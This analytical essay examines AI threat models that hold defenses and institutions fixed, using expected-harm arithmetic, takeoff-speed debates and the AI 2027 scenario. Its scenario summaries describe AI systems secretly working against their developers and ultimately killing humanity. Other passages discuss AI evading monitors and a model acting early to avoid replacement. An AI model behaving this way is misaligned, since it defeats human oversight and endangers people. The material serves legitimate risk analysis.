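# AI threat models that hold the rest of the world fixed

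## What a threat model holds fixed, and why

In AI safety, a threat model is an account of how an AI system could contribute to a serious harm. It covers who or what would cause the harm, the capability and steps involved, and the defenses they would face. Threat modeling comes from computer security, where engineers describe a likely attacker before deciding what to protect. AI companies use threat models to choose which capabilities to test for before releasing a system. Governments draw on them when writing rules for the most capable systems, and researchers use them to argue about how likely a catastrophe is.

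A threat model describes the world around an AI system as well as the system itself. A program that writes convincing fraudulent emails is much more dangerous to a company where one email is enough to release a payment than to one whose staff phone the supplier first. Many threat models nonetheless assume, explicitly or not, that defenses, institutions, infrastructure and other actors' tools stay as they are while AI capability rises. This fixed-world assumption is often sensible for a short forecast. Over several years, it becomes a strong claim about what companies, governments and attackers will do, and it can make a risk look larger or smaller than it is.

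### The parts of a threat model

Threat models vary in how finely they divide up a threat. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) uses "threat model" for any systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Estimating risk numerically takes more detail. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI begin by choosing an actor, a target and a method of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks yield 560 combinations, so they keep the plausible ones, favoring attacks that have been common and those where AI seems likely to help the attacker most.

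In a threat model of a gang that extorts money from a hospital by locking its files, the gang is the actor. Its capability is an AI system that writes malicious software and the emails that carry it. The steps are to get one employee to open an attachment, spread from that computer to the hospital's servers, encrypt the records and demand payment. The hospital is the target. Its defenses are email filters, staff training and backup copies. The harm is canceled operations and the cost of recovery. Of these six parts, only the capability is a property of the AI system.

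A simple formula turns the parts into an estimate:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Attempts are usually counted over a year. Murray and colleagues build on the same three terms but split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, because AI could draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

The chance of success is usually a product in its own right. If an attack needs *k* steps, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that step *i* works given that the earlier steps worked, then

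chance of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

In a hypothetical attack, an attacker who must succeed at five steps, with a 40% chance at each, has about a 1% chance overall. An AI tool that raises the chance at each step to 50% raises the total to about 3%, so modest help at every step triples the chance of success. But a defender who lowers the chance at one step from 50% to 16% brings the total back to 1%, provided the attacker has no other way in.

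The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a related formula from national security, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and gives cases in which the factors changed over time. Mass vaccination sharply reduced the risk from polio even though the virus still exists. The risk from ransomware, the kind of attack the hospital gang uses, grew as attack tools and markets for software flaws spread while many important systems stayed poorly protected. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did damage far beyond its original target because it spread automatically across connected networks.

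All three factors in the expected-harm formula depend on the rest of the world. The number of attempts depends on what attackers expect to gain, whether the police catch them, and diffusion, which is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other users, companies and countries. Diffusion also gives defenders the capability, so its net effect on the chance of success depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much a given capability or investment helps attackers compared with defenders. That balance varies by field. *Small models, big threats* (2026) contrasts spam, where automated senders and filters have evolved against each other for decades, with biology, where designing and releasing a pathogen with AI's help might be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. Harm per success depends on backups, spare hospital beds, and how many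 other services fail when one does.

The factors also affect one another, so the Federation of American Scientists treats its formula as a heuristic. Attackers adapt, weaknesses shift as defenders respond, and the consequences of one attack change the incentives for the next. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more attackers would probably try if success became more likely, but they leave this effect out of their calculation.

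### Stated, defined or unnoticed

Some authors state explicitly that they are holding the world fixed. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI (AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology) by supposing that it arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's. He took the word from "nowcasting", in which a forecaster estimates who would win an election held today, an easier question than who will win the real one. He meant the answers as a starting point, after which one could ask which expected changes in the world would alter the advice. Karnofsky also pointed out that if transformative AI arrives soon, in a world that has barely changed, the transition from today's world to one with transformative AI has to be very fast. He thought reality would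 probably differ from his scenario on that point.

Bales separates threat models that argue for a picture of the future from conditional ones, which assume the picture and assess the risk of catastrophe if it came true. His own is conditional. He supposes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. Other things still change in his model, since he expects AI to spread through the economy and the military and to help produce new technologies. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI strengthens cyber defense more than cyber offense, because he is interested in the scenarios that go most severely wrong. Because he states these assumptions, readers can see what they would need to check before treating his conclusion as a forecast.

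A fixed world can also sit inside a definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019, pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main illustration is a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

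- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

The definition holds policing, governance and motives fixed while letting technology change. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when affordable protection becomes available, and he argues for speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones because the order in which they arrive can decide the outcome. He also does not predict that the default condition will last. He estimates that continuous surveillance of everyone on Earth, one way out of that condition, would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output, though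 he acknowledges that it could have serious downsides. Better policing would therefore not refute the hypothesis, which already allows for it. Forecasting catastrophe from the hypothesis requires the further premise that policing and governance will stay weak while technologies that could change both keep improving.

The assumption that the rest of the world stays fixed is hardest to examine when nobody has written it down. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, observes that most current risk models are snapshots of a likely line of attack against an assumed level of defense. A snapshot can be corrected if it includes a date and a description of the defenses, but these are lost when people repeat only the result. The claim "This system makes an attack three times as likely to succeed" holds only for targets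 defended as they were when someone made the estimate, though it sounds like a fact about the system. The assumption can also go unstated in a policy that measures new systems against the tools of a particular year, or in a scenario where one company's AI advances and everyone else's stands still, as critics say happens in the forecast AI 2027.

### Reasons for the assumption

A changing world is hard to model. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten possible pairwise correlations, and a model with ten parameters has forty-five. Letting defenders respond to attackers adds parameters, most of them backed by little data, so the result can look more precise but be less reliable. Murray and colleagues need up to a month of part-time work from scarce experts to estimate a single scenario. They justify a static design partly by noting that they look only one year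 ahead. That is a fair defense for such a short period, though Jackson and colleagues doubt that one representative attack can capture even a year of risk, given how quickly both sides change their methods. One remedy is to keep each model static and replace it often, but participants in the workshop worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

Holding the rest of the world fixed also isolates the effect of a single cause. An economist estimating how a tax on sugary drinks affects sales reasons "all else equal", holding incomes, tastes and the prices of other drinks constant. The result shows the effect of the tax alone, but it is a poor prediction of sales ten years later, because manufacturers will change their recipes and shoppers will find substitutes. For bigger changes, economists use general-equilibrium analysis, which lets prices and behavior in many markets adjust to one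 another. This suggests that the fixed-world assumption is safest when the change under study is too small to have much effect on the rest of the world. That is probably true of a slightly better tool for writing fraudulent emails, but it is not true of an AI system that could do most intellectual work, because security teams, police forces and drug companies would be using it too.

Another reason to hold the world fixed is caution, since a planner who counts on defenses that nobody has built may end up without them. Bales compares his approach with NASA's study of ways a space mission could go wrong, in which engineers look for plausible failures without having to prove that any will happen. But holding the world fixed is cautious only if the world would otherwise have become safer, and it is optimistic if the world would have become more fragile.

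The assumption may also sometimes be true. Karnofsky argued that the futures in which transformative AI comes soonest are the ones in which the world will have changed least and people will have the least time to react, which makes them worth studying in advance. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes how the amount of prior change depends on the path AI development takes. In its "silent intelligence explosion", artificial general intelligence arrives in a world much like the present one, with the main decision-making institutions little altered. In its "turbocharged economy", AI has by then become a much bigger political issue, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. A threat model that holds institutions constant could be about right on the first path but badly out of date on the second.

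### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers target a country's hospitals 100 times a year, 1% of attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs $10 million. Expected harm is 100 × 1% × $10 million, or $10 million a year. Then a new AI tool doubles the number of attacks and triples the chance that each succeeds.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
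|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool | 100 | 1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| AI tool, world unchanged | 200 | 3% | $10 million | $60 million |
| AI tool, better defenses and recovery | 200 | 1% | $5 million | $10 million |
| AI tool, greater dependence on vulnerable systems | 200 | 3% | $30 million | $180 million |

An analyst who holds the world fixed estimates the risk at $60 million. If the hospitals have since used AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, and have learned to restore their records faster, the true figure is $10 million. If they have instead moved scheduling, prescriptions and patient monitoring onto connected software that fails all at once, the true figure is $180 million. Holding the world fixed can therefore make an estimate too high or too low, and Jackson and colleagues say the same of any assessment that ignores how attackers, targets and defenses interact.

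Evidence that institutions are adapting does not show which error is more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that institutions may improve and still fall behind. In the hospital case, if defenses cut the chance of success from 3% to 2% and recovery cuts the cost of each success to $8 million, expected harm falls from $60 million to $32 million. That is still more than three times the harm before the tool appeared.

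The example also illustrates several terms that AI companies and regulators use. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with working without it. Here, it is the rise from 1% to 3%. A baseline is the state of the world, often in a particular year, against which an analyst measures a system's added risk. Absolute risk is the total risk, regardless of how much other models or tools already contribute. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with the system and the baseline. With the rest of the world unchanged, the absolute risk is $60 million and the marginal risk is $50 million.

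When the rest of the world changes, the choice of baseline matters a good deal. The tool's marginal risk is better measured against a world with the same changes but without the tool. In the row with better defenses, expected harm is back at $10 million, so a comparison with the year before the tool might suggest that the tool adds nothing. But if the same improvements also cut the chance of success by two-thirds in a world without the tool, 100 attempts with a third of 1% chance of success, at $5 million per successful attack, would cost about $1.7 million. The tool therefore still adds more than $8 million. In the row with greater dependence, expected harm would be $30 million without the tool, and the tool adds $150 million. The tool's marginal risk is thus roughly $8 million, $50 million or $150 million depending on the hospitals, although its effect on what attackers can do is the same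 in each case.

Real baselines are harder to find than invented ones. Murray and colleagues use historical records and case studies to estimate the success of attackers who use little or no AI. Jackson and colleagues expect such records to become scarcer as attackers adopt AI in ways that are hard for outsiders to see. Analysts who want a baseline without AI will increasingly have to rely on older data, from a time when defenses were also different.

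A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards under a company policy or a law. It is practical because a developer can test for an ability before releasing a system, when nobody can yet observe the harm. But Jackson and colleagues object that such a test does not show how probable or severe the harm would be. The AI tool is equally capable in the last three rows of the table, so a threshold set on its ability would trigger the same safeguards in all three, even though the expected harm ranges from $10 million to $180 million.

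## The argument that weaker AI will change the world first

AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will probably have predecessors that are almost as powerful. If people put those predecessors to work, the most dangerous systems will arrive in a world that earlier AI has already altered and partly defended. This is the co-evolution argument. It bears on almost every threat model that looks more than a year or two ahead, and it has four premises:

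- AI capability grows continuously, without a sudden jump from harmless to overwhelming.
- For any dangerous system, somebody therefore builds a weaker version first.
- The weaker version spreads beyond its developer.
- People put it to use, for defense as well as for attack and ordinary work.

Most of the older debate is about the first two premises, which concern how AI develops. The other two depend on hospitals, companies and governments. They are also compatible with the world changing without becoming safer, as when hospitals came to depend on vulnerable software. The best-known statements of the argument date from 2018 and 2019. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, later used a version of it to criticize the AI 2027 scenario.

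### Christiano's test of economic growth

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Bostrom, as AI Impacts summarizes him, called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead. By this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

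World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows by a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented economic upheaval, though unlike a fast takeoff it would give a few years' notice.

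The four-year doubling of output has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any economy would count as having a slow takeoff, because a year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which it also doubles. Suppose growth runs at 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% in successive years and then reaches 100%. Output rises by only 43% in the first four years, so takeoff counts as fast, even though growth visibly sped up every year. If growth instead runs at 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% before the year of 100% growth, output more than doubles in those four years, and takeoff counts as slow.

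Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a crude version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a crude version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect as a good one. He thought this reasoning had a strong historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He was not certain, and later put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

Christiano also thought that the threat models of people who expected a fast takeoff assumed a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He accepted that even a fairly crude general AI would almost certainly give its owner such an advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018, but he expected slightly cruder systems to be everywhere already when it appeared.

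The process could still be fast. Tom Davidson, who modeled takeoff in detail, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but very steep. Christiano himself warned that a slow takeoff would last only a few years and that people could easily waste them.

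Economic output is also an imperfect guide to danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, argued that humanity could pass a point of no return before growth accelerates at all, for instance if an AI system gained control of key institutions while the economy still looked normal. Conversely, output could double because companies are building data centers and robots, while hospitals go on running the same vulnerable software. Christiano's test measures how much AI has changed the economy, not whether those changes protect anyone.

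### Drexler's case for services before agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar conclusion by asking what form advanced AI would take. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed starting from the way developers produce AI. Most earlier studies of superintelligence imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals, a picture Drexler traced to idealized models of human decision makers.

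His talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) gives the reasoning. AI systems perform tasks, and they come from research and development. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI will come to automate it. Automated research then improves the technology that does the research, leading to what Drexler called comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that can perform any task people want done, including developing new services. Together, these systems can do what a general intelligence could, although none of them needs to be a general agent with its own goals.

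The order of arrival matters most for threat models, because if highly capable services come before a highly capable unified agent, people who want to contain the agent will already have strong tools for checking code, monitoring networks and designing safeguards. Unlike Christiano's argument, this one does not require a slow takeoff. AI-driven research could move very fast and still give many organizations powerful services before anyone has a powerful agent.

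This order is only a default, however. Developers can connect services to a system that plans and acts over many steps, and AI companies now sell language models as agents of this kind. Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler applied its framework to large language models and described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That description can be true even if services and agents arrive together, but defenders would then get a head start only by using the services sooner.

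### The case for a sudden jump

The opposing view goes back at least to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, debated the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest to overwhelming ability before the rest of the world had time to respond. Hanson expected progress to come from many teams making and trading many small improvements, so that no single project could pull far ahead. If Yudkowsky is right, holding the world fixed is close to accurate, since almost nothing outside the project changes between the last harmless system and the first catastrophic one.

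Christiano thought the best argument for a jump was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are not radically different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans transformed the planet. If AI crosses a similar threshold, the last system below it might be of little use to anyone and so change nothing. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every generation of their systems as useful as possible. He gave a similar answer to the argument about self-improvement, saying that before an AI can improve itself quickly, a cruder one will improve itself slowly.

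The reply is convincing about useful abilities but less so about dangerous ones. Developers optimize for sales, and commercially useful abilities have appeared in crude form first. An ability that nobody optimizes for, such as evading the people who monitor a system, could appear abruptly because there was no commercial demand for a cruder version.

A second line of opposition accepts gradual progress and doubts that it helps. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers what happens after developers learn to build AI that reliably does what its owner intends. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* anticipates a growing number of such systems, each capable of improving itself, until somebody uses one to take over. A simple formula shows the force of this. If each of *n* systems has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

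1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total probability is about 10% for ten systems and about 63% for a hundred. This calculation holds *p* constant as the number of powerful systems grows tenfold, but according to the co-evolution argument, *p* should fall as defenders acquire such systems too. Whether it falls fast enough to offset the growing number of systems depends on the offense-defense balance. If one attacker can do damage that a thousand defenders cannot prevent or repair, spreading the capability evenly makes the world more dangerous.

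Weaker systems may also expose the threat early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that a model expecting its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. Such a system would prefer a small chance of success to certain replacement, so the first attacks could come from AI no stronger than its human opponents. Defenders would then learn from the attacks that failed, though they would learn much less from a more patient system or one that conceals its failure.

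### From available to deployed

The weakest step in the argument is the one from widely available AI to working defenses. Even if capability grows smoothly and weaker systems spread widely, somebody still has to use them to build those defenses. Suppose an AI system can find flaws in the software that a hospital uses for patient records. The hospital is no safer on the day the system becomes available. The software's maker has to run it, confirm the flaws, and write and release repairs. The hospital's staff then have to check that the repairs do not disrupt medical equipment, and install them at a time when no patient depends on the records. A criminal with the same system only has to find one flaw and exploit it at a hospital that has not yet installed the repair.

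Much of the evidence for slow adoption comes from writers who are skeptical of sudden AI catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in safety-critical areas the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such products slowly, and a defensive tool that shuts down the wrong machine could do as much harm as a bad diagnostic tool.

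Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change partly because organizations adopt AI slowly. But slow adoption also holds back defenders, and they grant that attackers can skip organizational adoption. A criminal group does not need a procurement process, a safety review or a training program, and it can keep trying with a tool that fails nine times in ten.

How much the delay matters depends on how fast AI progresses. Let *G* be the number of years between the arrival of a system useful for defense and the arrival of the dangerous system it is meant to guard against, and let *T* be the number of years defenders need to fully adopt the defensive system. If they adopt it at a steady rate, the share who are ready when the dangerous system arrives is about *G*/*T*, up to 100%.

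| Years between the useful system and the dangerous one | Full adoption in 2 years | Full adoption in 10 years | Full adoption in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 30% | 15% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The figures are illustrative, and real adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, so even fewer defenders would be ready in the early years. The figures still show that continuous progress is not enough for the co-evolution argument. With three years of warning, as in Davidson's estimate, and the decades of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the dangerous system would arrive when about 85% of defenders had not finished adapting. A threat model that held those defenses fixed would be roughly right, even though capability had grown without a jump.

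Some defenders can adapt much faster than others. A browser maker can patch its software on hundreds of millions of computers in days through automatic updates, and an email company can improve its filters without asking its customers to do anything. A water utility may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown to replace one controller. The same AI system could therefore face strong new defenses in one sector and ten-year-old ones in another, and a single assumption about the world's defenses would be wrong for both.

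Deployment may also fail to give defenders the advantage. *You don't understand the offense defense balance* criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that safety depends mainly on speeding up defensive technology. Making a defense cheaper and better does lead people to deploy more of it, but the essay argues that innovation alone can't be relied on to put defenders ahead. Many tools serve both sides, since the system that finds flaws for the hospital's supplier also finds them for the gang.

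Whether slow adoption protects institutions depends on the threat. It does when the harm requires them to hand control to AI, such as letting it run a power grid or command weapons, and Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is best founded for these cases. When an outsider uses AI to attack institutions that have changed little, slow adoption leaves them exposed, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence supports a more pessimistic conclusion than they draw. The same evidence gives some support to people who expect a sudden takeoff, because it describes a world that stays nearly fixed even without a jump in capability. But it doesn't apply to AI companies or the largest software firms, which adopt new systems almost as soon as they exist and would be the first organizations to face a system that tried to seize control.

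Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capability from a takeoff in its impact. Long delays can make AI's economic impact grow more gradually than its capability. If delays shrink as AI improves, impact grows faster than capability. In the extreme case he describes, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers humanity. In that case, the world stays fixed because of decisions people made about weaker AI, and Christiano's test would have given no warning.

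Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They distance themselves from two groups. Technological determinists expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, so they pay little attention to institutions. Others treat existing organizations, professions and rules as fixed and try to make the technology fit around them. Either view can lead to a threat model that holds the rest of the world fixed, the first because it assumes nothing institutions do would matter, and the second because it assumes institutions should stay as they are.

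Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist predicts that AI will quickly cure most diseases, and a skeptic answers that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptic about trials, then ask whether computer simulation and regulatory reform could shorten them. In terms of the table above, they treat the adoption time *T* as something people can change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they prioritize resilience over attempts to restrict who has the technology.

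### Evidence from 2026 on the pace of progress

The table's other quantity, the time between a useful system and a dangerous one, depends on how fast AI is improving and whether it is now speeding up its own development. The leading companies gave conflicting signals in autumn 2026.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered a model that scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. On November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. According to The News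 International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

The two statements are compatible. Progress might have slowed without AI's help, so AI could be essential even if the trend still looks steady. The lab's position may also have changed between the report and the interview. But Kavukcuoglu did not give a rate, and frequent releases do not show that each model is a larger advance, so the October finding is still more informative about Google.

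Evidence about Anthropic points to a much faster pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7).

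They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The estimate surprised them, because in August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

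Several simpler methods gave broadly similar dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment put it in July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated put it in late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so they are not independent checks. Lifland and colleagues also caution that self-reports may be too optimistic and that their hurried modeling may contain errors.

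The group's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. By November they judged AI's contribution to the speed of research to be five months ahead of the scenario. This measure differs from the earlier grades, so it does not show that AI as a whole had overtaken the scenario, but the change shows how much a forecast of the time available to defenders can move in three months.

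Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt that most tests measure it well. The tests favor tasks whose success is easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. In their own first trials, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that the agents they tested can't fully automate research. It is weaker evidence about a company where people choose the questions and AI does most of the coding, an arrangement that is enough to produce a speed-up of the size METR estimated.

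Faster progress inside AI companies does not automatically make defenders adopt new tools faster. If the pace of AI progress doubles, three years of warning become eighteen months. If adoption still takes ten years, the share of defenders who are ready falls from 30% to 15%. To keep it at 30%, adoption would have to take five years, and a hospital cannot adopt tools twice as fast just because its software supplier writes code faster. Lifland and colleagues add that China would probably be able to steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A capability can therefore reach a rival government before most defenders at home have installed the tools that earlier AI systems made possible.

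## The AI 2027 scenario and the objection that everyone else advances too

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story giving their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive. In the "race" ending, which they wrote first because it seemed most plausible to them, the leading company continues development and almost everyone dies. In the "slowdown" ending, the company slows down in time to prevent this.

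Three months later, Vitalik Buterin objected that the race ending gives one AI immense powers while everyone else's ability to produce things and defend themselves barely improves. Kokotajlo and several other researchers answered him almost claim by claim. Their exchange shows what a forecaster has to assume about the rest of the world to predict this kind of catastrophe.

### How humanity loses in the race ending

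The leading AI belongs to OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals start three to nine months behind. During 2027, OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research and builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and secretly works against the company. Researchers find signs of this, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. (In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against.) Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

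By mid-2028 Agent-5 far surpasses the best people in every field, and most senior officials rely on its advice. It persuades the US military to give it a larger role, while the AI of DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, does the same in Beijing. By the end of the year, factories in special economic zones, where governments waive most regulation, are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace deal under which Consensus-1, a system they design together, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the goals of the AIs that designed it, though the governments believe it will serve humanity.

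In the AI 2027 scenario, the world has cures for most diseases and no poverty when Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They spread silently until almost everyone carries them, and then a chemical spray sets them off. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI leaders similarly fear a pathogen that spreads silently before anyone has perfected detection and prevention.

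Much changes in AI 2027 besides the leading AI. China disconnects its main AI site from outside networks, and American cyberattacks on it do little immediate damage. American regulators process new medicines faster than ever, and armies acquire insect-sized drones and larger drones to hunt them. But civil defense against disease seems not to improve. In July 2027 outside testers find that a new OpenBrain model can help amateurs design a biological weapon, and the government concludes that terrorists with a copy might well destroy civilization. The biological attack in the race ending comes three years later, and that ending describes no program of air filters, sensors or new vaccines in the meantime.

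Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a reason for part of this in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will improve mainly through better software, which needs no new factories or permits, so the result is "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". Companies may not release many new models during the takeoff, because they would rather spend their computing power on research. Publicly available models start a year or two behind the leaders, and the takeoff lasts only a year or two, so they would be only somewhat better than the best models of 2025 when the leaders pass human level.

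AI 2027 deliberately holds the rest of the world fixed in its account of 2027 and argues for doing so. That argument does not cover the next two and a half years of the scenario, when Agent-5 is on public sale and robots are rebuilding the economy.

### Whether the scenario contradicts itself

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) disputes the scenario's account of those later years. Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than in the scenario, but he sets that disagreement aside. He points out that, according to a graphic accompanying the story, even the pessimistic world has cured cancer and aging and can upload minds by 2029. He finds this incompatible with an airborne disease being able to wipe out the population in mid-2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's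 buildings.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong with his comments and denied any contradiction. He pictured the leading companies and their AIs spending 2028 buying, joining with or crushing their competitors. The new technologies would all be real, but OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs would be developing nearly all of them and cooperating against humanity.

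This answers the charge of inconsistency. A cure for cancer shows that somebody has mastered human biology, and that could be Consensus-1. But Kokotajlo acknowledged that, as far as he remembered, the scenario had not specified what happened to the competitors, so Buterin was right that it left an important assumption unstated. That assumption is that nobody outside the leading companies controls any of the advanced technology, not that technology outside them stands still. This is a claim about mergers, market share and regulation, and people can watch whether it comes true.

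### The arithmetic of an airborne attack

Buterin proposes countering the biological attack with defenses that were already in development in 2025. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove germs from indoor air. With continuous testing, people could learn within hours that they are infected, and environmental sensors could detect the genetic sequences of previously unknown viruses. He also hopes for treatments that strengthen the immune system against many diseases and are easy to manufacture locally.

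He guesses that these measures together would reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. His example multiplies a fourfold reduction from cleaner air, a threefold reduction from people learning at once that they should quarantine, and a 1.5-fold reduction from a stronger immune response in the airways:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people that one infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number of about 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.7 and 1.0, so measles would die out or just barely persist. A 10-fold reduction would lower it only to between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread. Buterin's statement that even measles could no longer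 spread is therefore true near the top of his range but false at the bottom.

The calculation also supposes that the measures reach everybody. If each measure works fully for a share *c* of transmission and not at all for the rest, and the shares overlap at random, the fraction of transmission that remains is

(1 − ¾*c*) × (1 − ⅔*c*) × (1 − ⅓*c*)

| Share of transmission covered | Reduction in spread | Measles reproduction number |
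|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.7 to 1.0 |

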